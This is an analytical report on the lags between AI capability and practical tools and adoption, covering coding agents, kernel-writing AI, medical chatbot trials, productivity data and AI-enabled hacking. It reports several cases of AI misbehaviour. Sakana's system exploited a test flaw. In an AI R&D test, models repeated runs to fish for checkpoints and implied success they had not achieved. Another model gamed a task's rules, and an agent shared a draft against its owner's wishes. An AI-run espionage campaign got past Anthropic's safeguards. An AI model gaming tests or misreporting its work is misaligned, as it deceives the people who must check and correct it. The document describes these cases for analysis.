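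Skilled users noticed the ability much sooner. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, early users of GPT-3 and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it, discovered the trick in July 2020. GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication when they asked for the answer directly, but it could succeed if they wrote a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed this widely, and several academic groups later rediscovered it. The ability therefore stayed hidden for only a month or two, and the 19 months are how long researchers took to publish a systematic test of it.

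*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* tested both the original GPT-3 and a version that OpenAI had trained further, which makes it possible to separate the prompt's effect from the model's. The table shows the percentage of arithmetic problems each version solved after seeing eight examples.

| | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
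| Later version (text-davinci-002) | 33.7 | 93.0 |

Better examples in the prompt added 36 points on their own, and the newer model added 26. Together they added 85, so about 23 points came from combining the two. The well-known jump from 17.7% to 78.7% after adding "Let's think step by step" also came from the newer model. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* found that the phrase raised the original GPT-3's score only from 3.3% to 19.0%. A user in 2020 who knew every trick in the paper would still have got wrong answers to more than half of the problems.

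Users eventually stopped needing the trick. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) describes how developers moved step-by-step reasoning into training, first in the scientific model Galactica, then in OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) gives an earlier example of the same shift. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used one network to choose moves and another to judge positions, and its successor AlphaGo Zero combined them into one.

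### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out 29 months after the first outsiders began using GPT-3, but OpenAI built it from a newer GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before the release. The gap for the GPT-3.5 model was therefore about ten months.

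In those ten months, OpenAI put the model behind a simple chat window and trained it further on conversations and on people's rankings of alternative replies. John Schulman, another of the researchers, said that scores on standard tests did not differ much but that ChatGPT was more accessible and easier to use. That suggests the further training worked mainly as a tool. But VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reports that OpenAI also gave developers a new model that week, text-davinci-003, which handled complex instructions better and wrote better long texts, so some of the improvement was available without the chat window. ChatGPT was also free, which must account for part of its popularity.

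Oddly, no outside developer built a successful chat product before OpenAI did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he expected somebody to do it and that OpenAI kept telling developers that people wanted to talk to the models. But for a long time OpenAI forbade developers to offer many kinds of chatbot. This rule, which OpenAI could have changed without writing any software, probably caused some of the delay.

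### Coding agents

Programmers first used language models to complete lines of code or to answer questions in a chat window, and copied the results into their programs by hand. A coding agent edits the files and runs the tests itself.

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, started building a prototype of the coding agent Claude Code that September, and Anthropic released a preview in February 2025, eight months after the model. The gap could reasonably be counted from the release of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, which would make it 15 months. In spring 2024, researchers at Princeton built a harness called SWE-agent, with which GPT-4 Turbo fixed 12.5% of a set of real software faults, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system. But few programmers would have wanted an agent that failed so often.

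Anthropic released a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same day as Claude Code, so we can't tell from the launch which mattered more. Later tests show that either a model or its tools can make a large difference. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of ARC puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness stopped discarding the model's private reasoning after every action and condensed old actions instead of deleting them. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, people spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The task was itself tool-building, so newer models can apparently speed up such work, at least when a person directs them.

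### Always-on assistants

A coding agent usually stops when it finishes a task. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes OpenClaw, a harness that runs continuously on the user's computer and periodically checks for something to do. It can read files, send emails and operate a web browser, and users give it instructions by text message.

Peter Steinberger's *Introducing OpenClaw* calls the software a "weekend project". Willison (2026) found in the project's records that Steinberger began it on 24 November 2025 as a way to relay WhatsApp messages, and was describing it as a personal AI assistant by 19 December. By the end of January, more than 100,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, though installing it still took some technical skill. On 25 February 2026 Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its agent for general work, but they ran only while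 the user's computer was awake.

Most of what OpenClaw added was ordinary software. The core of a smaller rival, NanoClaw, has only about 4,000 lines of code, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes. Programmers could have written something similar a year or two earlier, but the models probably weren't good enough yet. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the day Steinberger started the project, and Willison took the excitement in early 2026 as a sign that agents had become much more powerful in the previous few months.

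### AutoGPT, a harness that came too early

Programmers had written something similar in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March that year, and on 30 March the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT. A user gave it a goal, such as researching a market. The harness prompted the model to write a plan, criticise it and choose a command, such as a web search. It ran the command, added the result to the prompt and called the model again, without waiting for the user.

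AutoGPT gained more than 100,000 GitHub stars within about a month, faster than OpenClaw did. But it often repeated the same step, lost track of its goal or ran up a bill without finishing anything, and most people soon gave up on it.

Small errors add up quickly in a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability P and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes n steps with probability Pⁿ. At 95% per step it finishes a 50-step task only 8% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 61% of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This was about five minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR later estimated around five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

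AutoGPT's harness was also fairly crude, and SWE-agent showed that a better one could get more out of a GPT-4 model. But the same basic design failed in 2023 and gained lasting users 32 months later, which suggests that AutoGPT mostly needed a better model. AutoGPT became popular more than a year before useful agents arrived, so GitHub stars are a poor measure of usefulness, and that applies to OpenClaw's stars too.

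### Comparison with older technologies

In the AI cases, the gap lasted at most three months for skilled users and between three and 29 months for everyone else. These gaps are far shorter than the twenty years that large factories waited for suitable electrical equipment, or the six years that programmers waited for CUDA.

AI gaps were probably shorter because the missing tool was a sentence in one case and a modest program in the others. Its makers could also test it immediately on a model over the internet.

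But the record for AI models could not contain a twenty-year gap, because GPT-3 is only six and a half years old. A historian of factory electrification writing in 1889 would also have had too short a record. Reliable large motors had followed the first small ones within two years, so the historian might have concluded that the tooling gap was over, even though unit drive, which brought the larger gains, was still to come.

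Four cases are also a very small sample, and two of them start from the same model. All four are well known because somebody found the ability and built a successful tool, so the sample leaves out abilities that nobody has found. Some gaps also never close, because new models replace old ones so quickly. Hardly anyone was still using the original GPT-3 for arithmetic by the time researchers had worked out how to prompt it. The cases show that AI tooling gaps can be very short, but not what a typical gap is like.

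### AI that writes chip code

AI could shorten the gaps further by building the missing tools itself. Code for graphics chips is a good test case, since a shortage of it held back both early scientific users and Nvidia's rivals. A piece of code that runs on the chip, called a *kernel*, is easy to check because a program can time it and compare its output with a known answer.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write kernels for 250 tasks taken from neural networks. A kernel counted as a success if it was correct and ran faster than the version in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. With one try per task, the best models of early 2025 succeeded on fewer than 20% of tasks. On tasks of medium difficulty, DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 36% to 72% when it could use error messages and timings to revise its work over several rounds.

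Inflated claims of speedups, common in the early years of CUDA, soon returned. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system could write kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Within days, outside programmers found that some of the kernels were slow, and Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the test program.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has a better record because Google used its results. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs and scores each version automatically, and starts the next round of changes from the best ones. It made an important matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster by finding a better way to divide the matrices into blocks, the same kind of tiling that sped up Leiserson's programs. Google DeepMind said this kind of optimisation took days of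 automated work instead of weeks of engineers' time.

The faster kernel shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. Making a step 23% faster cuts its running time by about 19%, so by Amdahl's law this kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time. Even a very good kernel-writing system has to improve many pieces of code before training as a whole becomes much faster.

### AI that designs harnesses and training aids

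Models were improving prompts as early as 2022. That year, in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, researchers collected correct step-by-step solutions from a version of GPT-3 and used an automatic search to find the prompt that made those solutions most likely. The search found a longer version of "Let's think step by step", ending "to be sure we have the right answer", which raised the score on one set of arithmetic problems from 78.7% to 82.0%. The gain was small, but it came only six months after people had published the original phrase.

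*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) applied the idea to a whole harness. An agent running on an unchanged Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly rewrote its own software and kept the versions that worked. Over 80 rounds, the share of software faults it could repair rose from 20% to 50%. Its first harness was very plain, so some of the gain probably came from rediscovering features engineers had already built into other harnesses.

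Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, used one model to help train another. Reinforcement learning usually compares a model's good attempts at a problem with its bad ones, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. With G attempts, each with a chance p of success, the chance of getting a mixture is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

If the model has a 1% chance of success on each of eight attempts, it gets a mix of successes and failures only 8% of the time. If a hint raises its chance of success to 30%, it gets a mix 94% of the time. Researchers usually write such hints by hand. In AutoScaffold, a "teacher" model reads the student model's recent attempts, identifies what is going wrong and writes hints, which it revises or withdraws as the student improves.

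The table compares the trained students, working without hints, with students that had ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Task | Gain over ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulated home | 7.2 percentage points |
| Answering questions by searching | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | up to 2.0 points |
| Writing a correct kernel (KernelBench) | 3.0 points |
| Writing a correct kernel that beats PyTorch | up to 5.0 points |

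These gains are modest but consistent, and they depended on testing the hints on separate problems before using them. Without that step, success on the household tasks fell by 14.1 points, to about 7 points below what the students achieved with no hints. AI-written tools can evidently do harm if no person or machine checks them.

AI companies report much larger effects on their own work. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic gave that figure in a securities filing and said that the code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times its 2024 level. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an OpenAI model further training another model from fairly vague instructions. The article also reports Anthropic's statement that humans make less than 10% of the decisions about the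 direction of work between major breakthroughs.

Both companies benefit from looking advanced, though a false figure in a securities filing would carry legal risks. A bigger problem is that the amount of code is a poor measure of how many useful tools it produced, since forty-five times as much code could include many experiments that nobody uses again. Still, the figures make it unlikely that a shortage of programmers' time will hold up tools at these companies for long.

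### A test of inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with less favorable results, run by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

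On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain over the baseline. Its method also made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeating almost identical runs until one happened to do well. Correcting for both reduced the figure to 15%, which apparently came from techniques Sol had copied from earlier work. Fable 5 did not improve on the baseline. It also repeated runs, which it described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded, so researchers had to check everything themselves.

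Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seemed to know the paper from their training and still did not match its result. Fable 5 also failed to match it when the researchers gave the model the paper's text. These failures cast more doubt on the idea that AI will build missing tools than the failure to invent a method does, because every tool in the dated record required somebody to carry out a known or simple idea well, and none required a deep new idea.

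The test was hard because the models had to match a human success that Epoch AI had picked from the published literature, and journals do not record how many similar human projects failed. It also covered only one method, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. But other tests support the same conclusion. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to improve a training procedure and found that none of them produced a fundamentally new method. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 did better on a narrower task, setting a record for quickly training a small image-recognition network, while also exploiting loopholes in the rules.

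AI has done best where a program can score each attempt, for example by measuring a kernel's speed or running software tests. It can then make hundreds of attempts and keep the best, provided the scoring has no loopholes. Results have been weaker where somebody has to judge whether an idea is new or a finding is real. Gaps that depend on work a program can score should therefore shrink soonest.

### Delays that better software does not remove

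Even a perfect tool-building AI would not remove the need for things other than tools. A hospital would still need approval for a new system, access to patients' records, and staff who know when to overrule it. A chemical company would still need laboratories, and some AI research would still have to wait for data, as it did before AlexNet.

Office work also lacks complements, although the gaps are less visible. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards Epoch applies to people. The best two models scored 65% on average. Much of this work depends on background that employees pick up on the job, and somebody has to write that down or give the model access to it. If the models also misreport their results, as they did in the training test, an employer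 needs people with the time and knowledge to check them. Building tools faster makes the shortage of these people worse, because there is more to check.

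## Trials and surveys of people using AI

Almost anyone can type a question into a chatbot, but people often get much less from it than the model is capable of. Researchers have measured this gap in controlled trials. Usage records and surveys cover far more people but measure it less directly.

### A trial of medical self-assessment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested whether large language models (LLMs) help people decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use either one of three models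 or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose an action and named the conditions they had considered.

The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024. They also gave each model the full scenarios directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | No model provided |
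|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition: model alone | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 | – |
| Relevant condition: model, while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 | – |
| Relevant condition: participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | 47 |
| Right action: model alone | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 | – |
| Right action: participant's final answer | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | about 43 |

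People with a model were significantly worse than people without one at naming a relevant condition, and no better at choosing what to do. Heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that people without a model scored 47% on naming a relevant condition.

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they were given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversations where a participant described it. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least 34 percentage points lower still.

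Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, barely better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

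Accuracy fell much less for the choice of action, which matters more to a patient. The models alone chose correctly 56% of the time on average, compared with 43% for participants using them, and the difference for Llama 3 could have been due to chance. The participants were paid £2.25 to play a role and had nothing at stake. People who are ill might try harder, although the control group played the same role and still named more of the right conditions than the participants using the models.

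Ordinary tests of the models would not have revealed the problem. On some topics, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions while participants using it scored under 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a second language model that played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

### Better interviews and newer models

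All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether people using them would do any better. Later studies suggest that part of the problem was the interface, which left users to decide what to mention.

Doctors ask questions because patients may not know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the interview alone led to the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. Software can ask questions too, and *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues) found that a good symptom-checking app raised laypeople's accuracy in deciding what care they needed from 53.2% to 64.5%. With a language model, their accuracy stayed at about 54%.

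*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested, on a much larger scale, the effect of a chatbot's questions. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a Google chatbot, all built on the model Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a diagnosis. The researchers checked whether the chatbot's list of up to five possible diagnoses included the one the user had received from a clinician. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. Whether the chatbot followed the standard questions taught in medical schools or chose its own made no significant difference.

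Changing the instructions alone therefore recovered a good part of the first loss, the information that never reaches the model. The study did not measure the second loss, because it scored the chatbot's list and not what the user concluded from it. The accuracy figures also come from the minority of users who reported a diagnosis. Breda and Sunshine (2026) acknowledge in a summary of *SymptomAI* that some of these users may have been describing a chronic illness they had known about for years.

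Another Google experiment, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), compared a plain chatbot with versions that took users through the steps of preparing for a doctor's appointment. Users of the structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated their conversations more comprehensive, but the experiment did not measure whether the appointments went better.

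Some failures have nothing to do with users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on cases written by clinicians. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), however, the format of such a test affects how many failures it finds. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* found that only two of the versions tested beat laypeople on cases that were not emergencies, and those two recognised only half of the cases in which the patient could safely stay at home. Asking the model several times and taking the least urgent answer raised that share substantially. The paper recommends that only developers use this method, after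 further safety tests, so ordinary users would have to wait for a product that includes it.

None of these studies measured what members of the public conclude with the help of a 2026 model. The interface has clearly improved, but it is still unknown whether users' decisions have improved as much.

### Trained users and other tasks

People with medical training can benefit more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model diagnosed correctly 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did.

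Doctors have gained less from AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised trial, although the model did well alone. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than AI alone.

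Better diagnoses may not lead to healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinical officers in Kenya treated 9,691 patients in 2025, with help from a language model for about half of the patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the model, but the range of uncertainty ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. When failures are this rare, even a large trial can easily miss a modest benefit.

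Outside medicine, the benefit of pairing a person with an AI depends partly on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone. Working together improved on the person's own result by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but lowered the AI's result by 0.54 when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, adding a person will worsen the result on more tasks as models improve.

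The pattern has exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o answered 71% of questions correctly, which was better than the average person, but people working with it did better still. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, helped people beat their unaided scores. Some users were consistently better than others at working with a model, including on questions the model could not answer reliably alone. Working with a model is therefore a skill that people might be able to learn, and those who have it will get more out of a model than the average user in a trial. These differences in skill matter for misuse as well as for medicine, and researchers have run comparable trials with novices in biology.

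### What heavy use measures

Usage records cover millions of people doing their own work. In OpenAI's report of January 2026, ChatGPT Plus subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as many *reasoning tokens* as the median subscriber, who pays for the same service. Reasoning tokens are the text that a model produces while working out an answer. Per message, the difference was almost threefold. If largely the same people rank high on both measures, they also sent more than twice as many messages as the median subscriber. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as many tokens as the median subscriber.

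OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that subscribers in the leading ones used three times as much reasoning as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. But a subscription costs $20 a month, which is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who pay for it there may be unusually keen users. OpenAI acknowledges this bias, which makes the ranking a poor guide to how well a whole population uses AI.

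Heavy users of almost any product use far more of it than the median customer, so a sevenfold difference between heavy and typical users does not by itself show that typical users are missing something. Someone who mostly wants help with letters may have no use for more reasoning. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises the report for not addressing OpenAI's commercial interest and for treating heavier use of reasoning as a sign of greater productivity. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose work suits AI would probably both use more features and save more time.

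The report's figures on unused features are better evidence of a gap. Among people who used ChatGPT's business version at least once a month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% reasoning and 12% search. They already had access, so price was not the obstacle. But more than four in five had tried each feature, so most of the remaining gap must be in how often and how well people use them.

The gap in AI use between companies grew quickly in 2026. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the top tenth of business customers generated 8.3 times as much text per user in June as those in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. Typical firms also roughly doubled their use over the past year. Agents may account for much of the widening, since they produce a lot of text while carrying out long tasks and generated 64% of all business output in June. OpenAI concedes that a short answer can be very valuable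 and a long one may add little. The figures are good evidence that some firms began handing work to agents sooner than others, but weak evidence of a similar gap in anything that matters to their customers.

### Where work waits after AI speeds up coding

Software companies keep detailed records of each stage of their work, which makes it easier to see where a gain disappears. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, using a sample of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They counted *commits*, which are batches of changes saved to a project. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that a programmer directs step by step and 180% with agents that work on their own. But software releases rose by only 30%.

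The gain shrank further after release. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Some of the extra apps may have replaced others, or few people may have wanted them.

Their explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that extra AI is of little use without more human effort. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

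output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's contribution and H is the human contribution, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8, to match the 180% increase in commits, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI effort would raise it by only 26%. As with Amdahl's law for processors, the part that does not speed up soon sets the limit.

The limit may move if a firm changes how people work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the company later reversed no larger a share of them, which is encouraging about quality. But a pull request comes before a release, and developers with a target to meet have a reason to split their work into more pull requests,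 so the result does not contradict the smaller gain in releases.

Scientists report a similar build-up of unfinished work. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing. A longer backlog is not necessarily bad, because it can grow even when a laboratory tests more ideas than before. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, helped carry it out.

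Estimates of how much AI speeds up work can be badly wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a case in which participants and outside experts all predicted a large speedup, but AI slowed the work down.

### Firms and the wider economy

Official surveys usually ask businesses only whether they use AI. A firm where a few clerks draft emails with a chatbot therefore counts the same as one that has redesigned its work around agents, so adoption rates can be high long before output changes. The Census Bureau's factory survey for 2021 also came too early to cover today's chatbots.

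*The Organizational AI Gap*, written late in 2026 by a business professor (Mollick, 2026), described what executives were saying at companies that had adopted AI aggressively. At almost every company, a few teams of two or three people had reportedly become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year, but the company as a whole had not. The small teams worked faster than legal, marketing and other departments could handle, which led to internal disputes over how to coordinate the work.

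The productivity figures in these informal reports are impressions rather than measurements. Executives may remember the most striking teams, and a project that one team finishes quickly can create work for others. But the pattern fits the software records, in which large gains early in the process became small ones by the end.

Part of what Mollick describes is a missing tool. Today's products mostly serve one person at a time, so a company with 10,000 users has 10,000 separate assistants that do not coordinate their work. In a study that Mollick cites, Google researchers put an AI agent on more than 20 teams for five months. The agent did a lot of useful work, but when someone casually asked how a poster was coming along, it posted an unfinished draft that the owner had not wanted others to see. It also bothered senior people with minor problems. Better products might fix these problems,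 but deciding who should approve an agent's work requires reorganisation.

National figures show little gain from AI so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". Spending on data centres has raised output somewhat, but it would have done so even if nobody had yet found a good use for AI. Weak early figures cannot show whether the benefits are delayed, as in the J-curve, or small.

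### Dating the diffusion lag

The diffusion lag begins once ordinary people have a tool they can use, and trials are the best way to find out whether they have one. By that standard, the chatbots of 2024 were not yet usable for self-diagnosis, because people did better without them. Yet ChatGPT was already popular, and it had more than 800 million weekly users by January 2026. Unlike factory motors, an AI product can reach most of its eventual users before the tooling gap has closed for many of the things they want to do with it.

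Usage records can date the spread of a tool much more exactly than historians can for older technologies. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States. This is a large share less than five years after OpenAI's paper on Codex, and other countries were catching up. But usage records can't show how close adoption is to complete, because nobody knows how much code AI ought to be writing.

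Surveys are more useful for finding the next obstacle than for measuring how long it will last. Asking the same firms or laboratories the same questions every year would help, particularly if researchers also checked the answers against their output.

The lag for software depends heavily on whether it is measured to adoption by programmers or to an increase in software use. Many programmers had adopted coding agents within about a year of Claude Code's release in February 2025, but total software use had still not risen when Demirer and colleagues published their results 15 months after the release. Across the economy, productivity has not clearly risen in the four years since ChatGPT's release. The 15 months and the four years are minimum estimates, because neither lag has ended.

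## When added tooling has made AI models dangerous, and when it has not

A group of hackers was using Claude Code for espionage within seven months of its release, but total software use had still not risen after 15 months. This suggests that a dangerous use could appear early in a tooling gap, long before most of the good ones. A single skilled group with a working harness may be enough to do serious harm, while broad benefits come only after ordinary users have good tools and their organisations have adapted.

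The argument assumes that the model already has the ability, that a harness to bring it out is cheap to build, that a single group can do the damage, and that defenders respond more slowly than attackers act. If any of these assumptions is false, the danger comes later or not at all.

The third premise makes average results a poor guide. Suppose 1,000 groups each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding at some attack. Almost every group would fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A trial with 100 such groups would probably record no successes.

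The opening comparison is a little unfair, because it compares the first harmful use with widespread good use. Anthropic's engineers were building and trying Claude Code in late 2024, well before anyone detected the hackers. In this case, the harm came after people had begun to benefit from the tool, but before the benefit was widespread.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

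Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the number, speed and pattern of requests. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a system to attacking it. In one example, the model worked for two to six hours, then a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. The 80 to 90% estimate appears to leave out the time the group spent building its harness.

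That harness mostly connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools, with very little custom attack software. This supports the premise that the tool takes little work to build, at least for a group that Anthropic describes as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Anthropic expects that less experienced groups can do the same, but this case doesn't show that they can.

The model also overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Employers who use AI have the same problem, but hackers can tolerate errors better because a failed password does them little harm, whereas a wrong diagnosis in a hospital can kill a patient.

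Outside security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that others would need to check its account. Some also doubted the 80 to 90% figure, or thought that existing tools could have done much of the hacking. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use more AI. But it admitted that hackers had got past its safeguards, which makes it less likely that it invented the core of the story.

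### Cheaper models and better harnesses

Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls. It could not have stopped them from using an open-weight model on their own machines. How much a better harness adds to smaller or older models therefore matters for security.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software. The security company AISLE then showed some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised to small open-weight models. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that these models recovered much of the same analysis, and concluded that the advantage lies in the system around a model rather than in the model. AISLE sells such a system and Anthropic sells models, so both have a commercial interest in the question.

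The main objection is that AISLE made the task much easier. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the small models received the relevant part of the code, a description of the kind of flaw to look for and some hints. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* wrote that the models recognised the flaw in all 18 cases but also raised 12 false alarms out of 18. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), ten of them flawed. A tool with those error rates would find all ten flaws and report about 6,660 that do not exist.

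Fort replied in a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that these were toy experiments. He wrote that AISLE's full system had found new flaws in very well-tested software such as curl, FreeBSD and OpenSSL, and had sometimes done better than Mythos. This is stronger evidence for the value of a good harness than for the value of small models, because the full system may also use larger models.

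Two later projects tested the question more systematically. *HoF-Bench* (2026) put ten inexpensive models into a harness and had them look for real flaws that AI had already found, and a judge scored their answers blind. It followed a smaller experiment, much like AISLE's, in which the models' ranking changed from task to task, so a flaw that one model misses may be easy for another to find.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared a minimal prompt with richer tools and context across several models. The richer set-up greatly increased the number of flaws the weaker models found, weighted by severity, but barely helped the strongest models. Some cheap models also found flaws that more expensive set-ups had missed. Brilliantov and colleagues similarly found that strong agents needed little harness in machine-learning competitions.

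If this pattern holds, later tooling will add most to models already released. Many of these have open weights, so nobody can recall them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that users can also remove the models' safeguards.

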